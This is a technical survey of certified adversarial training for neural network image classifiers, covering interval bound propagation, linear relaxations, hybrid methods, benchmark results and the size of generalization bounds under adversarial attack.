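Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the adversarial loss, while certified training, as Mao and colleagues describe it, typically minimizes an upper bound. Certified training computes a guaranteed margin for each training image and lowers the loss at that margin. This objective is a surrogate adversarial loss, so training directly reduces the surrogate training risk in the generalization bound. PGD training does nothing to keep the slack small, so its networks can have a surrogate loss near 1.

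### Wong and Kolter's linear program

Wong and Kolter's method of 2017 keeps the upper line of the triangle relaxation but uses a single lower line parallel to it. Only unstable hidden units, whose input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, need this approximation. For these, set λ = u/(u − l) and use

λz ≤ ρ(z) ≤ λz − λl

For example, if l = −1 and u = 3, ρ(z) lies between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) lists three other methods equivalent to this one, including DeepZ.

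The method bounds the margin by working backward from the output. It replaces each unit with its lower line if the unit's weight in the margin is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. The bound is then linear in the units one layer further down, and the same step repeats until the input, where only a constant and a linear function with some coefficient vector w̄ remain. The adversary's effect on a linear function has a formula, which gives a penalty of ε‖w̄‖₁ for an ℓ∞ attack.

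Wong and Kolter derived this backward pass from the dual of the linear program. Every feasible dual solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin, so the network can be trained with any feasible solution that is differentiable with respect to the weights, without solving the linear program. Finding l and u takes the most computation, because each hidden unit requires its own backward pass.

Both hidden units stay active in Network B from the comparison of the two surrogates, so this method gives the exact worst-case margin of 1.98. Interval bounds give 1.58. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network to a certified error below 6%.

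### Interval training with a growing ε

IBP is much cheaper but very loose on a network with random weights. Gowal and colleagues therefore introduced the surrogate gradually. As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes the procedure, training may begin with a few epochs on the ordinary loss. It then raises ε slowly from zero to its final value, over hundreds of epochs in the original version. Meanwhile the objective

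κ · ℓ(f(x), y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ_IBP(f; x, y)

moves from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss as κ falls from 1 to 0. A small ε keeps the intervals narrow while the weights adjust. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule with a special initialization, batch normalization before every ReLU and a penalty that controls which units are active.

Theory suggests that training a network on the surrogate can remove most of the surrogate's slack. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) shows that IBP training converges, and that the accuracy IBP then certifies closely matches the network's true robustness. The result applies to wide enough networks with one hidden layer, when the perturbation radius ε is small enough.

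### When Khim and Loh's bound applies

IBP computes the tree transform, so Khim and Loh's theorem covers feed-forward ReLU networks trained with IBP, as long as the weights stay within limits chosen before seeing the data. Applying it to networks trained in practice involves some further details:

- Convolutions are allowed because they are matrices with repeated entries. Biases fit in if the network carries a constant 1 that the adversary can't change, and batch normalization can be merged into the weights once training has fixed its statistics.
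- Instead of one set of limits on the weights, one can fix a whole list in advance and divide the failure probability δ among them.
- IBP training minimizes cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, so one has to recompute the training term with the ramp loss. A low IBP cross-entropy still helps, because the ramp loss is never more than 1/ln(1 + e^(−γ)) times as large, or about 3.2 times for γ = 1.
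- With several classes, the training term must use separate intervals for the class scores, even if the training code merged the last layer with the comparison between classes.
- The training term averages over the original images, without the random crops and flips used in training.

The theorem covers PGD-trained networks too, but IBP training makes the training term smaller. It may also reduce the complexity term if it produces weights with smaller norms.

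### Mixing intervals with attacks

Networks trained purely on IBP lose a lot of ordinary accuracy. Later methods recover some of it by using the intervals more sparingly. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, reimplemented the main ones in a single library:

- CROWN-IBP computes intervals for the hidden layers and a tighter linear relaxation for the output.
- SABR runs PGD to find a damaging input, then applies IBP only to a small box around it, whose radius is a fixed fraction of ε.
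- TAPS splits the network in two and uses IBP for the first part and PGD for the second, so that the overestimate and the underestimate partly cancel.
- MTL-IBP minimizes (1 − τ) · ℓ_PGD + τ · ℓ_IBP for a fixed weight τ.

CROWN-IBP still minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial loss. The other three do not guarantee an upper bound, so *CTBENCH* classes their losses as unsound. For example, on the one-input network where FGSM failed, with ε = 0.1, PGD started at x = 0 stops at −0.1, where the ramp loss is 0.7, but the true adversarial loss is 1. If SABR uses boxes with radius 0.4ε, its box runs from −0.1 to −0.02 and misses the damaging inputs above 0.05, so its loss is also 0.7. The IBP loss is 1, so the MTL-IBP loss is 0.7 + 0.3τ, which is below the true loss for every τ below 1.

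In general, MTL-IBP's loss is an upper bound on an example only if τ is at least

(ℓ_adv − ℓ_PGD) / (ℓ_IBP − ℓ_PGD)

If PGD finds the true maximum, the surrogate is an upper bound on the adversarial loss for any τ. *CTBENCH* searched values of τ between 0.4 and 0.6 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but only 0.01 to 0.05 at ε = 2/255. With τ = 0.01, the surrogate is an upper bound only if the IBP loss exceeds the PGD loss by at least 100 times the amount by which PGD falls short of the true maximum. Plain IBP training can also fail to give an upper bound if κ stays above zero, because the ordinary loss can be far below the adversarial loss.

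The most recent methods keep this design. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) starts from CC-IBP, which averages the attack and IBP margins rather than their losses. The new method, CC-Dist, trains a teacher network against PGD, then trains a second network with the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for departing from the teacher's activations in the last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses an adversarially trained teacher, and describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods.

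A certificate computed after training can be valid even if the training loss was unsound. Researchers usually verify these networks with branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases where an unstable unit is on or off until each case is easy to settle. This step matters most at small ε. When *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* retrained SABR with SABR's published settings at ε = 2/255, a linear relaxation certified 46.3% of test images. The original SABR paper reported 62.8% using branch-and-bound.

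For such networks the surrogate training risk under IBP can be large, which makes Khim and Loh's bound weak. The alternative from the previous section is to certify the training images by branch-and-bound and bound the adversarial Rademacher complexity directly. In the same study, verifying ten MTL-IBP networks on the CIFAR-10 test set took 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds per image. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 training images for one network would take about 100 hours.

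### Current results

The table gives test accuracies in percent. The *CTBENCH* results appeared at a conference in 2025. The SortNet row comes from *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* by Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), who trained the network with ten million additional generated images. SortNet's architecture limits its Lipschitz constant.

| Data and ε | Training | Source | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
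|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | *CTBENCH*, 2025 | 88.7 | 72.4 | ≈ 0 |
| | IBP | *CTBENCH*, 2025 | 67.5 | 56.1 | 56.0 |
| | MTL-IBP | *CTBENCH*, 2025 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 |
| | CC-Dist | De Palma, 2026 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | *CTBENCH*, 2025 | 78.7 | 35.9 | ≈ 0 |
| | IBP | *CTBENCH*, 2025 | 48.5 | 35.5 | 35.3 |
| | MTL-IBP | *CTBENCH*, 2025 | 54.3 | 36.0 | 35.4 |
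| | CC-Dist | De Palma, 2026 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |
| | SortNet, extra data | Altstidl and colleagues, 2023 | 54.8 | – | 41.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | *CTBENCH*, 2025 | 26.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| | CC-Dist | De Palma, 2026 | 43.9 | 32.3 | 27.6 |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, 2026 | 39.8 | – | 30.7 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-Dist | De Palma, 2026 | 28.6 | 18.4 | 14.1 |

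The zeros for PGD mean the verifier certified none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma tried 500 images and certified 1.2% of them for a PGD-trained teacher at ε = 2/255 and none at 8/255. A TinyImageNet teacher reached 17.4%, so certification sometimes succeeds for PGD-trained networks.

For the IBP networks, certified accuracy is within 0.2 points of accuracy under attack, so the verifier leaves almost no inputs undecided. For CC-Dist at ε = 2/255, the difference is about 6 points.

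Progress at 8/255 has almost stopped. Shi and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 35.0% for IBP in 2021, and the best figure for the ReLU networks in the table is 35.4%. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tuned older and newer methods equally carefully and found only modest differences between them at this radius. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited here, since Lipschitz architectures do better. Brau and colleagues put the record without guarantees much higher, at 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, for a network trained on 300 million generated images.

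### Does the surrogate loss generalize better?

The surrogate generalization gap is easy to measure for IBP, because bounding every training image takes little computation. But papers on certified training rarely report certified accuracy on the training set, so most evidence about the gap is indirect.

*CTBENCH* comes closest. Its networks often overfitted strongly when trained with the hyperparameters published for earlier methods. Mao, Balauca and Vechev then increased an ℓ1 penalty on the weights until training and validation performance roughly matched. The remaining gap is small compared with the 49 to 59 points for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Yin and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues. But this comparison favours certified training, because its regularization was chosen to close the gap. The "validation" images were also the test images. When *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms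 in IBP-based Certified Training* tuned on held-out training images, the test results were worse at nearly every trade-off between standard and certified accuracy, though having fewer images to train on may have contributed.

The ℓ1 penalty can't be the whole explanation. For IBP at ε = 8/255, the best setting in *CTBENCH* was no ℓ1 penalty, and the smallest penalty tried lowered certified accuracy from 35.3% to 34.4%. The IBP loss is itself a strong regularizer, because most combinations of weights give loose intervals. The same architecture reaches 91% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 79% with PGD, but only 49% with IBP. If training and test performance roughly match, the IBP-trained network also fails on about two thirds of its training images under attack. Such a poor fit to the training set limits how much worse the network can do on test images.

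A flexible enough network can overfit when trained on a surrogate loss. Without dropout or extra data, SortNet's certified accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.5% when Altstidl and colleagues doubled the training time to 6,000 epochs. With the shorter training, adding dropout raised accuracy to 39.7%. With ten million generated images and no dropout, the network reached 41.4%, and longer training raised this to 41.8%. Across their models, the gap between training and test accuracy was a good predictor of how much the generated images would help. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% certified accuracy for Lipschitz networks.

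Some errors seem to come from the images themselves. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 452 were not certified for any of six networks trained with different methods at ε = 0.3. If the networks' errors were independent, the expected number would be zero.

The regularization can also help against attacks. Networks trained with FGSM sometimes suffer catastrophic overfitting, where accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, prevented this by combining the FGSM loss with an IBP loss. When they trained shallower networks for longer on CIFAR-10 with large ε, pure IBP also gave better robustness to attacks than training against ten-step PGD.

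### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Jovanović and colleagues prove that a tighter surrogate would train at least as good a network as a looser one if training always found the best weights. If relaxation A is strictly tighter than relaxation B, then A certifies every image that B certifies on the same network. The best network for B is therefore at least as good under A, and the best network for A is at least as good under A as that one.

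In practice the opposite usually happens. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness separately, by how many images each relaxation certifies on an ordinarily trained network across a range of ε. Higher scores mean tighter bounds:

| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
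| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

HBox did worse than IBP, although it is provably tighter. CROWN-IBP (R) uses the tighter relaxation throughout training instead of returning to IBP, as is usual. IBP also did best on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and did only slightly worse than CROWN-IBP (R) in one of the two FashionMNIST experiments.

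Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to two properties that make a loss hard to minimize by gradient descent. The first is discontinuity. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by either 0 or z, depending on which of −l and u is larger. Take an input x between −1 and 1 and the output ρ(x + w) + 1, where w is a trainable weight. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP finds it. CROWN also gives 1 when w ≤ 0, but for w just above 0 it switches to the lower bound z, and its bound on the output drops to nearly 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump.

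The second is sensitivity. The slope λ = u/(u − l) is a ratio of quantities that both depend on the weights, and each layer combines many such ratios. If the first-layer weights move a distance δ along the gradient, IBP's output bounds are piecewise linear in δ, while those of DeepZ and CROWN are ratios of polynomials. The degree of these polynomials can be up to 2 · 3^(L−2) · m^(L−1) for L weight matrices and layers of width m, which gives an upper limit of 60,000 for L = 3 and m = 100. The actual degree may be lower, but functions of this kind can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

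Each relaxation that did worse than IBP has at least one of these defects, but with only five relaxations this is weak evidence of a cause. A more controlled experiment changed IBP itself. One version widened every interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount. Another widened the intervals by less, so its bounds were tighter, but the amount jumped as the weights changed. At one setting, the continuous version reached 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST, while the tighter version reached 81.8% with few jumps but only 57.0% with very many. Tightness therefore helps training until the discontinuities become too frequent. No comparable experiment tested sensitivity. Attempts to repair the tighter relaxations usually improved one property but worsened another, and none outperformed IBP.

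Later work has partly resolved the paradox. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* averages the loss over random changes to the weights, which smooths out the jumps. With this smoothing, tighter relaxations trained better networks than IBP in many settings with the same architecture. *CTBENCH* still describes intervals as the most effective approximation for training.

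Careful tuning also changes the ranking at small ε. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, CROWN-IBP reached 60.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, compared with 56.0% for IBP, and had higher standard accuracy. The training runs with the best certified results at this radius kept more of the tighter relaxation until the end. At 8/255, training had to switch almost entirely to intervals, and IBP remained slightly ahead in certified accuracy, with 35.4% against 34.4%.

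## How large are the guarantees in numbers?

Certified training lowers the surrogate training risk, but the bounds also include a complexity term. The losses never exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous, meaning it would hold for any network.

### The tree-transform bound

Take a binary classifier with two hidden layers (L = 3) and n = 60,000 training examples, the size of MNIST. Suppose the inputs have Euclidean length at most 10 and ε = 0.1. Let the first layer have a Frobenius norm of at most 10 and rows of dual norm at most 5. In each of the two later layers, let the largest row sum be 5. With γ = 1, the published bound of Khim and Loh gives

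product of the later row sums: 5 × 5 = 25

norm product: 25 × (10 × 10 + 5 × 0.1) = 2,512.5

depth and sample size: (√(4 ln 2) + 1) / √60,000 = 2.665 / 244.9 = 0.01088

complexity term: 2 × 2,512.5 × 0.01088 ≈ 54.7

The theorem thus limits a loss that can't exceed 1 to about 55. The confidence term adds only 0.017 at 95% confidence.

The attack contributes 2 × 25 × 0.5 × 0.01088 ≈ 0.27. Almost all of the bound would remain if there were no adversary, so its size is a problem of norm-based bounds in general. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following:

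| Setting | Complexity term |
|---|---|
| As above | 54.7 |
| No attack (ε = 0) | 54.4 |
| Row length instead of Frobenius norm, 500 equal rows | 2.7 |
| Row sums of 18, as for random Gaussian layers of width 500 | 709 |
| Ten classes instead of two | 2,187 |

The third row of the table uses the sharper form of the lemma, which requires only the length of a single matrix row (here 10/√500 ≈ 0.45). This bound comes closest to being informative, and the attack accounts for a tenth of its total.

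For the complexity term to drop below 1, the norm product would have to fall below 1/(2 × 0.01088) ≈ 46. Shrinking all the weights isn't enough, because the term depends on the norm product divided by γ, and the margins shrink too. The norm product is also an upper limit on the score that any network in the class can give to any allowed input. So γ must exceed about 2% of this limit, and for a complexity term of 0.1 it must be about 22%. Most training images must also have guaranteed margins of at least γ, or the training term becomes large. A network could meet these conditions in principle, but only if its typical margins are not far below the largest its weight norms allow.

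### The SDP bound

For the theorem of Yin and colleagues, take one hidden layer of 500 units, 784 inputs and ten classes, with the same n, ε and γ. Let every image have length 10, so that ‖X‖_F = 10√60,000 ≈ 2,449. Let both spectral norms be at most 2. If each first-layer row has an ℓ1 norm of 5, then b₁ = 500 × 5 = 2,500, and ten output vectors of length 1 give b₂ = 10. With the constants as published, the two main terms are

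data factor: 60 × ln(60,000) × ln(1,568) × 2,449 / 60,000 ≈ 198

norm factor: 2 × 2 × ( 1,250^(2/3) + 5^(2/3) )^(3/2) ≈ 5,190

ordinary complexity: 198 × 5,190 ≈ 1.03 million

attack: 2 × 0.1 × 2,500 × 10 / √60,000 ≈ 20

The ordinary complexity term is about 50,000 times as large as the attack term, although the attack term alone would make the bound vacuous. The constant 60 and the two logarithms together contribute a factor of about 4,900 to the ordinary term, which would still be about 210 without them.

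No choice of weights can rescue this bound at n = 60,000. The training term is below 1 only if at least one image has a margin above γ, and no margin can exceed √2 · ‖W₁‖_σ‖W₂‖_σ · 10. The norm factor, in turn, is at least 2^(3/2) · ‖W₁‖_σ‖W₂‖_σ, because neither the sum of a matrix's absolute entries nor the sum of its row lengths is ever below its spectral norm. Dividing one by the other cancels the weights, and the ordinary term must exceed

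120 · ln n · ln(2d_max) / √n ≈ 40

With images of equal length and this input dimension, no network could get a bound below 1 with fewer than about 300 million training examples. The corresponding minimum for the tree transform is only about 0.02, so its bound is not ruled out in the same way.

### Norm-based bounds on trained networks

Bounds that avoid surrogates and treat the adversarial loss directly are also far too large. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, evaluated such a bound on trained VGG-19 networks. Their proof shows that the smallest margin in the ball is about as stable under small weight changes as the ordinary margin, with the input length B replaced by B + ε. The robust bound therefore has the same form as the standard one:

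| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gap, in points | 1.13 | 9.21 | 23.61 |
| Standard bound | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Robust gap, in points | 9.67 | 51.41 | 78.82 |
| Robust bound | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

The bounds rank the three datasets correctly and are larger for the adversarially trained networks, whose gaps are also larger. But they don't predict how much the gap grows. On MNIST, the robust gap is 8.6 times the standard gap, and the bound is 2.4 times as large. On CIFAR-100, the gap is 3.3 times as large and the bound 49 times.

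### A held-out set does much better

Suppose someone trains a network, fixes it, and then measures its certified error on N fresh examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_rob(f) ≤ certified error on the fresh examples + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

where the loss is the 0–1 loss. For N = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the last term is √(2.996/20,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

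The certified error is a surrogate adversarial loss, so its expected value is at least the robust risk. The network was fixed before the fresh examples were drawn, so its certified errors on them are independent and have the same mean. The bound has no complexity term because it covers only this one function. Any sound verifier works, including branch-and-bound with a time limit, because an undecided image counts as an error.

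When errors are rare, the exact binomial distribution gives a tighter upper bound on the risk than Hoeffding's inequality. With 200 errors in 10,000, the binomial bound is about 2.25% and Hoeffding's is 3.2%. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) recommends this kind of test-set bound, which goes back to Langford in 2005, as a principled way to certify a model.

A held-out certificate requires test examples that aren't used for training, and it covers only the network tested. Retraining the network or adjusting a hyperparameter after seeing the result invalidates the calculation. For example, *CTBENCH* used the CIFAR-10 test images to guide its tuning, so the 64.7% certified error of its IBP network at ε = 8/255 doesn't strictly guarantee a robust risk of at most 65.9%. If the list of candidates is fixed in advance, choosing among 1,000 networks raises the margin added to the certified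 error only from 1.2 to 2.2 points. Like the uniform bounds, a held-out certificate assumes that its examples come from the distribution on which the network will be used.

A held-out set also doesn't help when the verifier can certify almost none of a network's predictions. The certified error is then near 100%, as it is for many PGD-trained networks, and the guarantee is vacuous however many fresh images there are.

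### What the uniform bounds add

The theorems of Yin and colleagues and of Khim and Loh hold for every network in the class at once, so one can train and choose a network using all the data and still apply the bound to it. One can even minimize the bound during training. A test set allows neither, because it can only evaluate a network that has already been chosen.

The uniform bounds also show which properties of the weights could matter, namely the ℓ1 norm of the first layer under an ℓ∞ attack and the row sums of the later layers in the tree transform. Test results can show that one network is more robust than another, but they don't explain why. Yin and colleagues argue that norm-based bounds for ordinary networks tend to match experiments once they are normalized by the margin. Even a bound that is far too large could help in this way if it ranks networks correctly, though the VGG-19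 results only partly support this.

For a particular network, however, these bounds are weaker guarantees than a test set provides. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) describes capacity-based bounds as typically vacuous for modern overparameterized models, even without an adversary.

### Non-vacuous bounds on the robust risk

Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) proved the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks under attack in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*. They combine a surrogate adversarial loss with a PAC-Bayesian bound for a network with random weights.

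The surrogate comes from randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the network predicts that class with probability p > 1/2 under this noise, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the smoothed classifier's prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, this radius is about 0.5. The surrogate loss is 0 if the prediction is correct and the radius is at least the attack size, and 1 otherwise. Computing it doesn't require a search over perturbations. Sampling the noise gives a lower bound on p that holds with high probability.

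The theorem then limits the robust risk to the largest value q that satisfies

kl( surrogate training risk ‖ q ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

Here kl is the divergence between two biased coins, Q is the trained distribution over weights, and Q₀ is a prior distribution that doesn't depend on the n examples. For example, a surrogate training risk of 30%, a divergence KL(Q‖Q₀) of 590 and n = 60,000 give a bound of 36.7% at 95% confidence. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same noise, the divergence depends on how far the trained weights have moved from the prior, relative to that noise. The bound contains no product of norms over the layers, which is probably the main reason it is so much smaller.

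Mustafa and colleagues obtained bounds below 1 for a network with 4.8 million parameters on MNIST and one with 41 million on CIFAR-10. The bounds were barely above the certified error on held-out images, and this gap was not noticeably larger for the larger network. Training against attacks improved the certificates without widening the gap much.

These guarantees apply to smoothed networks with random weights under ℓ2 attacks, not to ordinary deterministic networks trained with PGD or IBP. The prior also had to be learned from data. On CIFAR-10, a network trained from a data-independent prior did no better than random guessing. Examples used to learn the prior can't be reused in the bound, so the method loses part of its advantage over using a held-out set. Training and certifying one CIFAR-10 model took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

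*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier paper by Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), reports smaller bounds, but for a weaker kind of risk. They trained weighted votes of decision trees to tell ones from sevens in MNIST under ℓ2 attacks of size 1. With PGD-based noise in both training and testing, the test error was 2.1% and the bound 6.5%. When an example counted as an error if any of 100 sampled perturbations fooled the vote, the test error was 2.5% and the bound 14.3%. Viallard and colleagues prove that both risks are at most the robust risk, so these bounds, like bounds on the FGSM loss, do not by themselves bound the robust risk. Their theory limits the difference from the robust risk by a distance between the sampled and the worst-case perturbations, but Mustafa and colleagues point out that this distance is very hard to estimate.

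Compression is another way to bound adversarial risk, used in *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (2019). It replaces a network with a simpler one that behaves almost the same, so the complexity term in the bound depends only on the simpler network.

### Recent progress without an adversary

Bounds on the ordinary risk have improved much faster. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) reports a bound within 8.0 percentage points of the test error for an unmodified, deterministic ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 examples. The bound is the sum of the error of a simple decoder that uses the network's internal representation, the rate at which the decoder and network disagree, and a measure of training stability. The proof doesn't use weight norms. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) similarly bounds the risk of a target network by adding the risk bound of a second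 model, which is easier to certify, to the disagreement between the two.

Extending this approach to the robust risk would require limiting the two models' disagreement over the whole ball around each image, because models that agree on an image can disagree on a perturbed version of it. This again involves a maximum over inputs, though a verifier could bound it on each image.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker apply interval propagation to the training process instead of the input. They compute intervals containing all the weights that training could produce if someone replaced a few training examples, and use these intervals to bound how much the loss could change. A correction for having seen only one dataset multiplies the certified sensitivity by about 3.9 at 95% confidence when their smoothing parameter is 1/√n. The resulting bounds on the ordinary generalization gap are orders of magnitude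 tighter than those from other sound computations in experiments ranging from toy datasets to classification heads on large language models.

Their theorem does not assume the loss is convex or smooth, so in principle one could apply it to the IBP loss to bound the surrogate gap. The intervals would then have to cover changes in both the weights and the input, which would probably make them looser. The theorem also bounds only the average gap over possible training sets, so even a small bound would not by itself certify a particular trained network.
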